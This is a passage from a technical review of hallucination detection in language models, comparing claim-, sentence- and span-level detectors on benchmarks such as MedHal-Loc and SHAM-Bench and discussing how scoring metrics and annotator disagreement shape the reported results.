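The researchers also tried using the lowest claim score in each response instead of the mean, and the correlations fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The mean also beat the minimum in the SummaC results. The correlations fell partly because each response's grade was the average grade of its parts, and one doubtful claim among 22 has little effect on an average. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that the minimum may still be preferable in high-risk uses, where the aim is to catch any unsupported claim.

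### Error rates at the two units

The percentages in the table show how much correct text an editor can lose by deleting whole sentences that contain errors. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the grader accepted 72.3% of the claims but only 46.2% of the sentences. An editor who deleted every faulty sentence, using a perfect sentence detector, would remove about 54% of the sentences, although only about 28% of the claims were wrong.

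An average biography from this model had 4.4 sentences and 22 claims, of which about six were wrong. If faulty sentences contain as many claims as other sentences, deleting them removes about 12 claims, roughly six of them correct. The number of correct claims lost is probably somewhat higher, because a sentence with more claims is more likely to contain an error.

If errors fell at random, with 28% of claims wrong, only about 20% of five-claim sentences would be free of errors, but the grader accepted 46%. Errors evidently cluster in certain sentences, so deleting whole sentences discards fewer correct claims than a calculation that assumes random errors suggests.

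The two percentages also cover different material. Bouchard and colleagues left subjective claims out of the claim figures, because nobody can definitively verify them, but kept the sentences that contain them. A sentence with four accurate facts and a remark about the subject's "lasting influence" might therefore fail because of the remark. Based on the paper's counts, this exclusion removed about a quarter of the claims in Llama 4's biographies. If the share was the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and if the grader would have rejected all of the excluded claims, then 47% of all claims would be unsupported instead of 28%. That last assumption is extreme, but the exclusion surely accounts for some of the gap between 28% and 54%.

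Few AI developers publish error rates at more than one unit. OpenAI has done so for several models, though with responses instead of sentences as the larger unit. The chart of ChatGPT traffic that supplied the claim counts earlier belongs to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and OpenAI gives these rates in it:

| Model | Claims that are wrong | Responses with at least one major wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
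| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The response rates are surprisingly low. If errors were independent, a 4.5% error rate per claim and about 7.5 claims per response would put at least one error in 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, six times the figure in the chart. Some of the difference arises because the response rate counts only "major" errors, while the claim rate also counts small ones. The clustering of errors in the same responses presumably accounts for more of the difference.

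The two rates also improve by different amounts. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong claims fell by 65% and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, as described earlier, the claim rate improved far more than the response rate, so readers cannot work out one rate from the other.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's ChatGPT update, again covers both units. A grading model with web access checked responses to three sets of prompts: requests that call for many facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. OpenAI chose hard prompts, so the rates do not describe everyday use.

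A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dropped the claim rate. It reports the share of responses with any error and how often the model repeats the specific error that a user had reported. The repeat rate concerns a particular mistake, so it depends on where the response goes wrong, but only for mistakes that users had already noticed.

### Dropping the less confident half

With a score for each claim, a program can remove the claims that score below a threshold and have a language model write a new response from the rest. This method, called *uncertainty-aware decoding*, is not possible with a single score for the whole response. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Filtering improved accuracy for all five models on both datasets, by varying amounts.

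The gain is large, and so is the price. Out of 100 claims, the filter would have the following effect.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Kept | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Dropped | 27 | 23 | 50 |

The filter removes more than four-fifths of the wrong claims, but also 27 of the 72 correct ones, so more than half of the claims it removes are correct. In an average biography, it removes about six correct claims and five wrong ones, and leaves about one wrong claim.

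Neither accuracy nor FActScore measures this loss, because both are calculated only from what remains in the text. A biography cut down to the subject's name and nationality could score 1.0. The losses are also unlikely to be random, because claim-response entailment gives higher scores to claims that most samples repeat. A true but unusual detail is therefore more likely to be removed than the subject's profession, even though the unusual details may be the reason somebody asked.

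The experiment also doesn't show how much the smaller unit contributed to the gain, because the researchers did not filter sentences for comparison. A perfect sentence detector would remove about as much text and leave no errors. The study's sentence detectors were far from perfect, and filtering with them would probably have done worse than filtering claims.

Bouchard and colleagues also warn that a filtered response sounds more confident than the original. A reader whom a few odd details would have made wary may trust the cleaned version, including a wrong claim that the filter missed. Their software therefore returns the original response and the score of every claim along with the rewritten text. An editor might do better to use the scores to decide which claims to check first, and to delete claims only after checking them.

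### Limits of the claim as a unit

To highlight or replace an error, a program must still match the reworded claim to the original words, as Yeh and colleagues had to do for HalluEntity. Uncertainty-aware decoding avoids this step by rewriting the response, but the rewrite can introduce new errors.

Scores also depend on how the splitting model divides the text. The instructions in the CVS Health study include a worked example about the astronaut Michael Collins, in which one sentence yields eight claims. Three of them overlap: that Collins was the Command Module Pilot, that he held this post on Apollo 11, and that he held it on Apollo 11 in 1969. If the text had the year wrong, one of the eight claims would be false; the wrong mission would make two false, and the wrong post would make three false. A single error would lower the share of correct claims to 87.5%, 75% or 62.5%. A splitting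 model that wrote each detail only once would produce different numbers from the same text. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn against comparing claim-level results that rest on different splitting rules.

However, this overlap can help locate errors. If the claim about the post is true and the one that adds Apollo 11 is false, the error must be in the mission.

Some claims are too small for the question-based method to check well, because it needs a question that has the claim as its answer. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a claim taken from a sentence that calls Ryan a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has five correct answers, so a model that has learned all five may still give a different one each time, which looks like uncertainty. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. The full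 sentence avoids these problems because "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer.

A smaller unit improves detection only if the detector can judge it on its own. With the question-based method, sentences scored higher than claims on the biographies for all five models, with a best AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69 compared with 0.62 to 0.65. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with the same idea, but their claims were larger and often combined several facts. The CVS Health researchers suggest that a unit between the sentence and the single fact might suit this method better.

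Scoring claims also takes more computation than scoring sentences. Each sentence contained about five claims, so claim-response entailment needed about 250 comparisons per prompt, while sentence-response entailment needed about 50. On one modest graphics processor, scoring claims took two and a half hours per model and dataset and scoring sentences took half an hour, not counting the time to generate the samples. Splitting the response into claims also takes one more call to a language model. Five samples worked nearly as well as ten, and using five would halve the number of comparisons.

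The graph-based method required about three times as many comparisons as claim-response entailment and had almost the same accuracy. The question-based method was the least accurate of the three, even though it requires many calls to a language model. It uses one question per claim and six answers to each question, so a response with 25 claims takes about 175 calls.

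## Whether detectors point at the error: the MedHal-Loc experiment

Vendors and researchers often call a medical detector explainable because it breaks a response into small pieces and judges each one. *MedHal-Loc*, a June 2026 benchmark by Chen, Lu and colleagues, tests on medical text how often the piece with the worst score contains the error, which the CVS Health study did not test. Chen and colleagues included their own detector in the test.

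### One planted error per statement

The benchmark starts from medical statements that a research abstract supports. A language model inserted exactly one error into each and recorded the words it had changed, so the researchers knew where every error was without asking annotators to find it. They made 300 statements, 75 for each of four types of error:

- *Entity substitution*: a wrong name or term, such as "HARI" where the original had "SPI".
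- *Relation error*: a wrong connection between two things, for example the false statement that something is "protective against their growth".
- *Mechanism misattribution*: a wrong biological cause, such as "EGFR overexpression".
- *Invention*: a made-up fact, such as a median survival of 27 months.

Each detector divides a statement into units and ranks them from most to least suspect. The top-ranked unit counts as a hit if it shares at least one word with the planted error, ignoring common words and words shorter than four letters. In five statements the error contained no qualifying word, which left 295 for scoring.

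This rule is lenient. For the Belmar biography, a detector that picked the whole sentence about his birth would score a hit because the sentence contains "Ramos" and "Mejia". The rule also compares words without checking their positions, so if a later sentence correctly said that Belmar exhibited in Ramos Mejia, picking that sentence would count too.

### The correction for unit size

A detector that picks larger units is more likely to hit the error by chance. In a three-sentence biography with one error, a random sentence contains the error a third of the time. If the text is only the sentence about Belmar's birth, every sentence detector hits the error, however bad it is. Cutting that sentence at its commas gives three pieces, and only the last contains "Ramos Mejia", so a random piece contains the error a third of the time.

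Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the hit rate of a random unit. If a detector divides statement $i$ into $k_i$ units and $m_i$ of them overlap the error, then over $N$ statements

$$\text{lift} = \text{hit rate} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i}{k_i}.$$

The table gives results for three of the four detectors that mark parts of a text. The sentence detector is the entailment variant of SelfCheckGPT, which compares each sentence with resampled answers. The clause detector simply splits the statement at punctuation and conjunctions and runs an entailment model on each clause, with the source as evidence. The third, AdaTriple, is the researchers' own detector.

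| Detector | Unit | Some unit covers the error | Top unit hits | Random unit hits | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | Sentence | 100% | 81.4% | 68.7% | 12.6 |
| Entailment by clause | Clause | 99.7% | 62.0% | 41.7% | 20.3 |
| AdaTriple | Triple | 59.3% | 39.3% | 36.0% | 3.3 |

The clause detector improved on chance more than the sentence detector did, although its raw hit rate was 19 points lower. SelfCheckGPT, the sentence detector, hit about 81% of the errors, but a randomly chosen sentence would have hit 68.7%, so its scores added only 12.6 points over chance. (Subtracting the rounded rates gives 12.7.) The clause detector's scores added 20.3 points.

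The chance rate for sentences is so high because the statements are short. They are derived from the conclusions of research abstracts in *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), which average about 43 words in the expert-labelled part of the collection. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that every statement had one or two sentences and that only one of them overlapped the error. A chance rate of 68.7% would then mean that 37% of the statements were single sentences, where the detector cannot pick the wrong one. To score 81.4% overall, it would have to pick the right sentence in about 70% of the two-sentence statements, compared with 50% by chance. That would show a real ability to locate the error, but a much weaker one than 81.4% suggests.

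Lift doesn't completely remove the effect of unit size, because its maximum depends on the chance rate. The maximum was 31.3 points for sentences and 58.0 for clauses. SelfCheckGPT, the sentence detector, reached 40% of its maximum, and the clause detector reached 35%. By this measure, the sentence detector ranked its units slightly better, and the clause detector's advantage is that a hit leaves the reader with less text to search. The clause detector also had the source, while SelfCheckGPT had only resampled answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between them comes from unit size.

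### FAVA and a differently computed lift

The fourth detector, FAVA, is a seven-billion-parameter model that marks faulty phrases. Mishra, Asai and colleagues introduced it in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024). At least one of its marked spans overlapped the planted error in 55.3% of the statements, compared with about 18.8% for random marking. This 36.5-point difference was the largest in the experiment.

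FAVA's number cannot be ranked with the other three. FAVA returns only the spans it marks as wrong, about 1.3 per statement, and does not rank them. Chen and colleagues therefore counted a hit if any marked span overlapped the error, and compared the result with marking text at random. The formula above would not work here because when a detector marks a single span, a random choice among its spans always picks that one, so the lift is zero even if the detector is right every time.

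All of the statements contained an error, and FAVA marked something in 85.4% of them. Out of every 100 statements, it marked the right place in 55, only the wrong place in 30, and nothing in 15. If any mark counted as a success, its score would be 85 instead of 55.

FAVA did best on relation errors (66.7%) and wrong entities (64.3%), and worst on invented facts (33.3%). Chen and colleagues suggest that an invented fact is harder because it replaces nothing in the original. FAVA may have had an advantage overall, since it learned from text in which other models had inserted errors, much like the text in this test.

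### AdaTriple: errors that never became triples

AdaTriple is the most elaborate of the four and the kind of design people recommend for clinical audits. It turns a response into *triples* of subject, relation and object, such as (Belmar, born in, Ramos Mejia). One program tags the medical terms, and another matches them to entries in Hetionet, a *knowledge graph*, which is a database of things and the relations between them. The version used here has 8,397 entries. An entailment model then helps to score each triple. In principle, a reviewer can read the suspect triple to see which claim the system flagged.

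Its top triple overlapped the error in 39.3% of the 295 statements, compared with 36.0% expected for a random triple. The lift of 3.3 points has a standard error of 2.8, so the result is compatible with no ability to locate the error. It is also compatible with a lift of about 8 points, which would still be far below the clause detector's.

In about four statements out of ten, no triple contained any word of the error. For instance, the tagger had no entry for "Norway" as a medical term, and an invented remark about waiting times of more than six months produced no triple. Other statements produced triples that made little sense, such as "strategy – examined by – pill". AdaTriple succeeded when the error involved an easily extracted pair of terms, as when a statement wrongly named bipolar disorder as a cause of "diagnostic instability". Coverage was lowest for relation errors, at 44%, and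 highest for wrong mechanisms, at 79%.

Judging by Chen and colleagues' numbers, coverage and ranking both limited AdaTriple, although they conclude that only coverage did. When at least one triple covered the error, the top-ranked triple hit it 66% of the time (39.3 out of 59.3) and a random triple 61%, so better extraction alone would not have fixed AdaTriple. A perfect ranking of the same triples would have given a lift of 23.3 points, more than the clause detector achieved.

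The extraction problem appeared in an older experiment with real model output. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had a program flag every medical concept that appeared in a summary but not in the doctor's notes. On 100 summaries by language models, the program reached an F1 of 5.8% for finding the marked errors. GPT-4 reached 16.2%, which is also poor. Many of the marked spans did not correspond to any medical concept. The most common label, "unsupported word", covered 44 of the 114 errors.

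### A good detection score without good localization

Chen and colleagues also measured plain detection, meaning whether each detector could tell wrong answers from right ones, on five medical and scientific datasets.

| Detector | Mean F1 for detection | Lift for localization |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.611 | 12.6 |
| AdaTriple+ | 0.609 | 3.3 (for AdaTriple) |
| HHEM | 0.594 | No units to rank |
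| Entailment on the whole response | 0.575 | No units to rank |
| Model judge | 0.478 | No units to rank |

AdaTriple had the second-best detection score of the five detectors, almost level with SelfCheckGPT, but it could not point to the error. This is the paper's main finding, and it shows that a detector can have a respectable detection score and still fail to locate the error.

There is much less evidence for the broader claim that detecting errors and locating them are "decoupled". Only two detectors have measured values in both columns, because Chen and colleagues report no detection score for FAVA or the clause detector. The detection score for AdaTriple comes from a variant called AdaTriple+, and they do not explain how the two differ. They also measured detection on texts other than the 295 statements.

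Ranking second among these detectors also means little. HHEM had an F1 of exactly 0.667 on three of the five datasets. A detector that flags everything gets this score when half the items are wrong, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. AdaTriple+ scored 0.691 on one of those three datasets and below 0.667 on the other two. It may be fairer to call AdaTriple a mediocre detector with almost no ability to localize errors.

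The paper gives a localization rate of 0% for HHEM, whole-response entailment and the model judge. The rate is zero by definition because these detectors return a single verdict, with no units to test, so it is not evidence that the underlying models cannot tell where an error is. The clause detector runs the same type of entailment model on smaller pieces and localizes well above chance, which suggests that entailment models can locate errors. The judge might also have done so if the researchers had asked it to name the faulty words.

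Work from the following months also treats detection and localization as separate abilities. *MEND* (2026) found that they "need not improve together" in *world models*, which predict how an environment will change and can hallucinate impossible states. In a simulated maze, uncertainty about where an agent would go next made it harder to tell whether a predicted state was wrong, but the method could still identify the wrong parts of it. A method can therefore be worse at detection than at localization, as well as the reverse.

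Newer text benchmarks differ in how they combine the two scores. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) counts every error in a response as missed if the detector does not flag the response, so its score for finding spans also depends on detection. MedHal-Loc takes the most suspect unit even if the detector would not have flagged it. In that case a user would see no location, so the MedHal-Loc hit rates are probably higher than users would experience.

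The definition of a hit varies even more. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers that models wrote using software tools, requires the marked span and the true span to share at least 75% of the text they cover together. Measured in characters, marking "in Ramos Mejia" when the true span is "Ramos Mejia" would be a hit, since the two share 11 of 14 characters, but marking Belmar's whole sentence would be a miss, at 11 of 45. Both are hits under MedHal-Loc's one-word rule.

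### What planted errors leave out

Chen and colleagues describe their test as a necessary condition because a detector that cannot find one cleanly planted error is unlikely to find messier ones. That seems right for AdaTriple, but the results for the three detectors that did well transfer less easily to real use.

Planted errors are probably too easy for SelfCheckGPT in particular, because resampled answers are less likely to repeat them than to repeat a model's own mistakes. Every statement also contains exactly one error, so the test cannot measure how often a detector points at something in a correct text, or show what it does with several errors.

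The sample is large enough for the main comparison but too small for the breakdown by type. With 75 statements, a hit rate near 40% has a standard error of almost 6 points. AdaTriple's lifts for the four types range only from 1.9 to 6.8, so their apparent rise with coverage could easily be noise. All the statements are in English and come from biomedical abstracts. A long chatbot answer would have many more sentences, which would lower the chance rate and make a hit more informative.

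### Errors without a single location

The researchers also tried to build a test from errors that nobody had planted at a known place. They took 40 wrong answers from *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and had three language models mark the spans they judged faulty. The models agreed closely, with a pairwise F1 of 0.87. A human expert then reviewed 18 of the answers, accepted the marked span in one, and partly accepted it in another.

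Most of these answers reversed a whole conclusion. One says that the type of tibial component in a knee implant has no significant effect on alignment and that the design of the femoral component is decisive, when the source concludes the opposite. The error is not in any single word, so correcting it would mean changing the verb phrase in the first half and removing most of the second. Chen and colleagues left these answers out of the scoring and concluded that natural hallucinations are hard to localize to spans.

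Finer detection is not always better. If a whole sentence is wrong, a sentence-level detector that flags it has located the error exactly, while a span detector that marks three of its words has found only part of the error. Mishra and colleagues have a separate category for statements that contradict the evidence entirely and cannot be repaired by changing a phrase, and they recommend deleting them. This category made up 18.1% of the errors in responses from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, all now long out of date, while wrong entities made up 48.3%.

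In some of the wrong answers in *MedHallu*, the error has no location. One example asks whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in patients with sepsis, and the faulty answer says that vitamin C is a water-soluble vitamin with a role in immune function. This is true but doesn't answer the question, so a detector can catch the error only by judging the whole response. Pandit and colleagues put 76% of their dataset in this category, which they call misinterpretation of the question, although many of the reversed conclusions evidently ended up there too.

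"Natural" is a misleading name for these errors, because Pandit and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B write them, with instructions to produce subtle, plausible falsehoods close to the correct answer. The questions come from *PubMedQA*, where the answer amounts to yes, no or maybe, so the obvious way to falsify a "no" is to write a "yes". For example, one correct answer says that a certain kind of small liver tumour is not an early cancer, and the false versions say that it is, each with an invented reason. The dataset was therefore bound to be full of reversals. The sample is also small, and one acceptance in 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to about a quarter.

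Errors that a model makes unprompted can look very different. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,000 answers by one Arabic model to questions about Islam, history, science and geography. Experts found errors in 1,789 answers and marked 2,419 spans, with a median length of six words. The faulty answers averaged 36 words, so a span usually covers a fairly small part of the text. The experts could mark the entire answer when no shorter span captured the error, but only 1.5% of the spans mark nonsensical or irrelevant answers. Another 1.1% mark logical errors, including statements that wrongly deny something true.

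The type of question probably explains most of the contrast. An error in a name, a date or a verse number fits in a few words, whereas an answer about whether a treatment works may reach the wrong conclusion. Patient summaries, which report many separate facts, seem closer to the first case. Only 7 of the 114 errors Hegselmann and colleagues found in them were contradictions.

Even there, people did not always agree on the errors. Two medical students marked the summaries independently, and both had found only 59% of the errors on the final list. Bekhouche and colleagues report much better agreement, a character-level F1 of 0.88, but their reviewers checked spans that an expert had already marked, which is easier than starting from unmarked text. Annotators also disagree about whole sentences. In *CARE* (2026), pairs of clinicians marked the hallucinated sentences in medical summaries, and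 their agreement ranged from an F1 of 0.44 to 0.80, depending on the pair and the dataset. Each clinician found between 2 and 32 such sentences per dataset, so a few disputed cases could change the F1 considerably.

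## Finding the exact words: SHAM-Bench and the disagreement over boundaries

MedHal-Loc gave a detector credit if the unit it rated most suspect shared even one word with the error. Detectors built to mark spans usually face a stricter test, in which evaluators compare every word or character the detector marked with those that annotators marked. In October 2026, *SHAM-Bench* applied this test to five span detectors and compared them with two sentence-level detectors on the same texts.

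### How the five detectors mark text

Two of the five detectors were trained on RAGTruth, a collection of responses from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The responses cover three tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and turning structured data into text. Its creators also used the collection to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. This detector reads the source and the response, then writes out the unsupported passages, which a program can locate by searching the response.

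LettuceDetect, from 2025, was trained on the same labels but is an *encoder*, a model that reads a whole text at once and computes a vector for each token instead of generating text. It classifies each token of the response as supported or hallucinated, and neighbouring hallucinated tokens form a span. It has about 0.4 billion parameters, so it takes little computing power to run.

The PsiloQA detector has the same design, but Rykov and colleagues trained it on spans that GPT-4o marked. To check these labels, they had three people mark 100 of the answers. They measured agreement by *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of characters that both marked divided by the number that either marked. IoU averaged 76.8% between pairs of people and was 71.0% between GPT-4o and the three people's combined marks. GPT-4o's labels are therefore usable, though somewhat less consistent than human ones.

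FAVA copies the response and puts markers around the unsupported parts. The fifth detector, GPT-5-mini, needs no special training. It receives the source and the response, with an instruction to quote whatever the source does not support.

Training made a large difference on PsiloQA's own English test answers. The best fine-tuned encoder reached an IoU of 70.7%, compared with 40.0% for Qwen2.5 32B prompted with three examples. Rykov and colleagues also had GPT-4o check single claims, as in FActScore, and marked the tokens that occurred often enough in unsupported claims. This method reached only 25.8%. Three scores based on token probabilities all had the same IoU, 45.7%, presumably because the best threshold for each flagged the whole answer. If so, the prompted model and the claim checker both scored lower than a program that flagged everything.

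### Scores by span and by sentence

*SHAM-Bench* combines nine human-labelled test sets with 6,461 examples in total. They cover six tasks: the three in RAGTruth, open questions without a source, biographies and machine translation. For open questions and biographies, GPT-5 searched for evidence that the detectors could use. A sentence counts as faulty if it contains any marked word. The table gives the average F1 over the six tasks.

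| Detector | F1 by span | F1 by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth model | 0.518 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted, with reasoning | 0.498 | 0.691 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.638 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.540 |
| PsiloQA model | 0.239 | 0.484 |
| MiniCheck | None | 0.632 |
| AlignScore | None | 0.595 |

MiniCheck and AlignScore judge whether a source supports a whole sentence, so they have no span score.

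F1 depends on how common errors are, and a larger share of sentences than of words contains one, so the drop from 0.691 to 0.498 does not measure only the difficulty of finding the exact words. In a text of ten sentences and 200 words, with a three-word error in each of three sentences, errors affect 30% of the sentences and 4.5% of the words. A detector that flagged the entire text would have an F1 of 0.46 by sentence and 0.09 by word for the same output. Comparing scores within a column of the table is therefore safer than comparing them across a row.

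*SHAM-Bench* appears to average F1 scores computed separately for each response, giving full marks when a response has no errors and the detector marks nothing. This brings the span-level and sentence-level scores closer together when most responses have no errors. GPT-5-mini scored 0.603 by span and 0.610 by sentence on RAGTruth's question answering, but 0.642 and 0.944 on Mu-SHROOM, a set of short answers in which about a third of the words are wrong.

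The choice of average also changes the level of the scores. *SHAM-Bench* reports a span F1 of 0.833 for LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's question answering, but *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which pools the characters of all responses, reports only 0.644. A clean response that the detector leaves unmarked adds nothing to a pooled score. Neither method is wrong, but a reader comparing scores across papers could easily conclude that one detector was far better than another.

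### Texts unlike the training data

The RAGTruth model leads the span column partly because about 41% of the benchmark's examples come from RAGTruth, including all the examples in two of the six tasks. The three tasks without any RAGTruth data (open questions, biographies and translation) are a fairer test for new applications. The averages for these three, calculated from the published task scores, are quite different.

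| Detector | F1 by span | F1 by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted, with reasoning | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| RAGTruth model | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| FAVA | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| PsiloQA model | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| MiniCheck | None | 0.70 |
| AlignScore | None | 0.70 |

On these tasks, both sentence-level detectors find faulty sentences better than any of the four fine-tuned span detectors. Someone using a small detector on an unfamiliar kind of text may therefore have to choose between one that flags faulty sentences more reliably and one that locates errors more precisely. GPT-5-mini scored highest in both columns, but each check requires a call to a much larger model.

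The same reversal occurs within a single task, summarization. On RAGTruth's summaries, the RAGTruth model had a span F1 of 0.835 and GPT-5-mini had 0.541. On summaries from another collection, FaithBench, they scored 0.323 and 0.387. FaithBench is evidently harder for both, so unfamiliar text explains only part of the RAGTruth model's drop, but the change in ranking is hard to explain any other way.

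According to *SHAM-Bench*, fine-tuned detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. RAGTruth's summaries contain few hallucinated words, and the model trained on them marks too little text in other datasets. The PsiloQA model marks too much because 96% of its training examples contain an error. Its span F1 on RAGTruth's summaries was 0.053.

More training data does not necessarily help. Rykov and colleagues trained one encoder on RAGTruth's question answering data, on the English part of PsiloQA, or on both, and tested it on English answers from Mu-SHROOM. The IoU was 40.3% with RAGTruth, 58.5% with PsiloQA and 55.9% with both. PsiloQA has more English examples, but its answers also come from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, which gives it an advantage on this test. On FAVA's test set, all three versions had an IoU below 15%.

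Prompted models depend less on such similarities, and they do better if they reason before answering. Reasoning raised the overall span F1 of Qwen3 4B from 0.298 to 0.442 and that of GPT-5-mini from 0.425 to 0.498. Much of Qwen3's gain came from flagging correct text less often, which raised its average score on responses without errors from 0.13 to 0.67. By contrast, a version of OLMo 3, another small model, hardly marked anything without reasoning.

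### Spans that the detector partly found or missed

GPT-5-mini had a span F1 of only 0.498, but its marks at least partly overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that annotators had marked, or 74.9%. Much of the apparent failure is therefore disagreement about where an error starts and ends, rather than overlooked errors.

However, two spans overlap if they share even one word, and the boundaries were often far apart. When GPT-5-mini marked too much, its span was on average 23 words longer than the annotators'. If the real error is five words long, a span that includes it and 23 other words has a precision of 5/28, or 0.18, and an F1 of 0.30. A 28-word span helps the reader little more than a warning about the whole sentence. When the model marked too little, its span was on average 31 words shorter than the annotators', so some of the human spans must have been very long.

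GPT-5-mini missed the other 2,524 spans entirely. GPT-5.4 categorised these misses and attributed 64% to errors in the human labels. In another 14%, the response overgeneralised from the source, and in 11% it added an unsupported detail, such as calling a restaurant casual when the data left the atmosphere blank. The rest involved facts attached to the wrong thing (7%) and subjective wording (3%).

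If GPT-5.4 was right, the score greatly understates the detector's performance. Removing the 64% would leave about 8,450 valid spans, of which the detector found 89%. But GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as the detector and may make the same mistakes. The category is also broad, covering acceptable paraphrases and stray fragments as well as plain mistakes. GPT-5.4 examined only the spans that the detector had missed, so nobody knows how many of the 7,542 spans the detector found were also mislabelled. *SHAM-Bench* calls the shares approximate.

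Human labels contain errors, including omissions. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked an older collection of labelled summaries. A language model suggested possible errors, and people decided on each one. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had passed as consistent, 128 contained at least one error. The original labels would have counted a detector's correct findings in those summaries as false positives, lowering its measured precision.

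### One error and several correct markings

Even careful annotators who agree on the error may mark different words. One RAGTruth response concerns two American employment laws. According to its source, one of them, the ADA, applies to private employers with four to fifteen employees, but the response says twenty or more. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, first describe the whole phrase about the ADA as hallucinated, then say that an ideal detector would mark the word "twenty". An annotator could reasonably mark more than that phrase, since the response also assigns the range of four to fifteen to the wrong law.

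Such differences can be measured with Mu-SHROOM, a dataset from a 2025 competition in detecting hallucinations in 14 languages, because it keeps each annotator's marks instead of merging them. The English test set has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, about eleven per answer. Belikova and Rykov compared the marks in pairs. Among 6,280 pairs in which both annotators had marked something but their marks differed, 22.3% were nested, meaning that both had marked the same number of passages but one had drawn wider boundaries.

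How much these differences matter depends on the metric. *Exact match* counts a span only if both ends match the reference. *Character F1* computes precision and recall over the marked characters, so partial overlap earns partial credit. IoU ranks the results for a single text in the same order as character F1 but gives lower values. Belikova and Rykov add *Span Coverage F1*. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span, and its recall is the share of reference spans that contain a predicted span.

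The sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" would be wrong if the source gave Belmar's birthplace as Ramos Arizpe. One annotator might mark only "Mejia", another "Ramos Mejia", a third "in Ramos Mejia", and a fourth everything from "born" onward. All four would have found the same error. A detector that marks "Ramos Mejia" would get the following scores.

| Annotator's marking | Exact match | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
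|---|---|---|---|
| "Mejia" | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| "Ramos Mejia" | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| "in Ramos Mejia" | 0 | 0.88 | 1 |
| "born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" | 0 | 0.46 | 1 |

In the last row, for example, the detector and the annotator share 11 characters. Precision is 11/11, recall is 11/37, and their harmonic mean is 0.46. The detector could not have avoided a poor score by choosing different boundaries, because any that agreed with one annotator would have disagreed with another.

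Belikova and Rykov ran the same comparison on the real marks. They treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and scored them against the characters marked either by a majority of the other annotators or by at least one of them.

| Metric | Against the majority | Against all marks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

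The same marks are scored in every cell, but the results range from 0.071 to 0.750. Widening the reference lowers the first two metrics because few people chose the wider boundaries, and raises the third because the wider reference contains most of what people marked.

The character F1 between one annotator and the majority is also a rough guide to how well a detector can be expected to do. That F1 was 0.653, and *SHAM-Bench* reports a span F1 of 0.642 for GPT-5-mini on Mu-SHROOM. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is measured over characters and the other over tokens, but they suggest that a score in the mid-0.60s on these answers may be close to the highest the labels allow.

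Scoring by containment doesn't penalise a detector for marking only the core of an error, but it also gives full credit to marks that are far too short. Belikova and Rykov tested marks of a single character inside each reference span. These covered 3.1% of the reference text and had an IoU of 0.031, but their Span Coverage F1 was a perfect 1.000. They therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a metric that measures overlap. That seems sensible, because a single marked character shows a reader where to look but not how much of the sentence to replace.

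### Describing the error in words

In their paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Peisakhovsky and colleagues propose writing a sentence that describes each error instead of marking a span. Their opening example is a summary that says the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were both 39. According to the source, Aldrin was 39 and Armstrong was 38. It is unclear which words to mark, because "both" is wrong only in combination with "39", and "39" is correct for Aldrin. A description avoids this problem by stating that the summary gives Armstrong's age as 39, while the source gives it as 38.

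A claim can also be too broad to locate an error. In another example, the police investigate Philips and allow it to continue operating, but the summary says that they ordered Amazon to cease operations. A claim checker would correctly reject that claim, but the rejection would not show whether the company, the order or the authority that gave it was wrong. Two separate descriptions would identify the company and the order as the errors.

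To test detectors on this task, the researchers wrote descriptions of the errors in news summaries, producing 1,405 examples. Only 25% of the explanations in the original dataset were usable as they stood. Many combined several errors, and some were vague or wrong. A language model then compared each detector's descriptions with the human ones.

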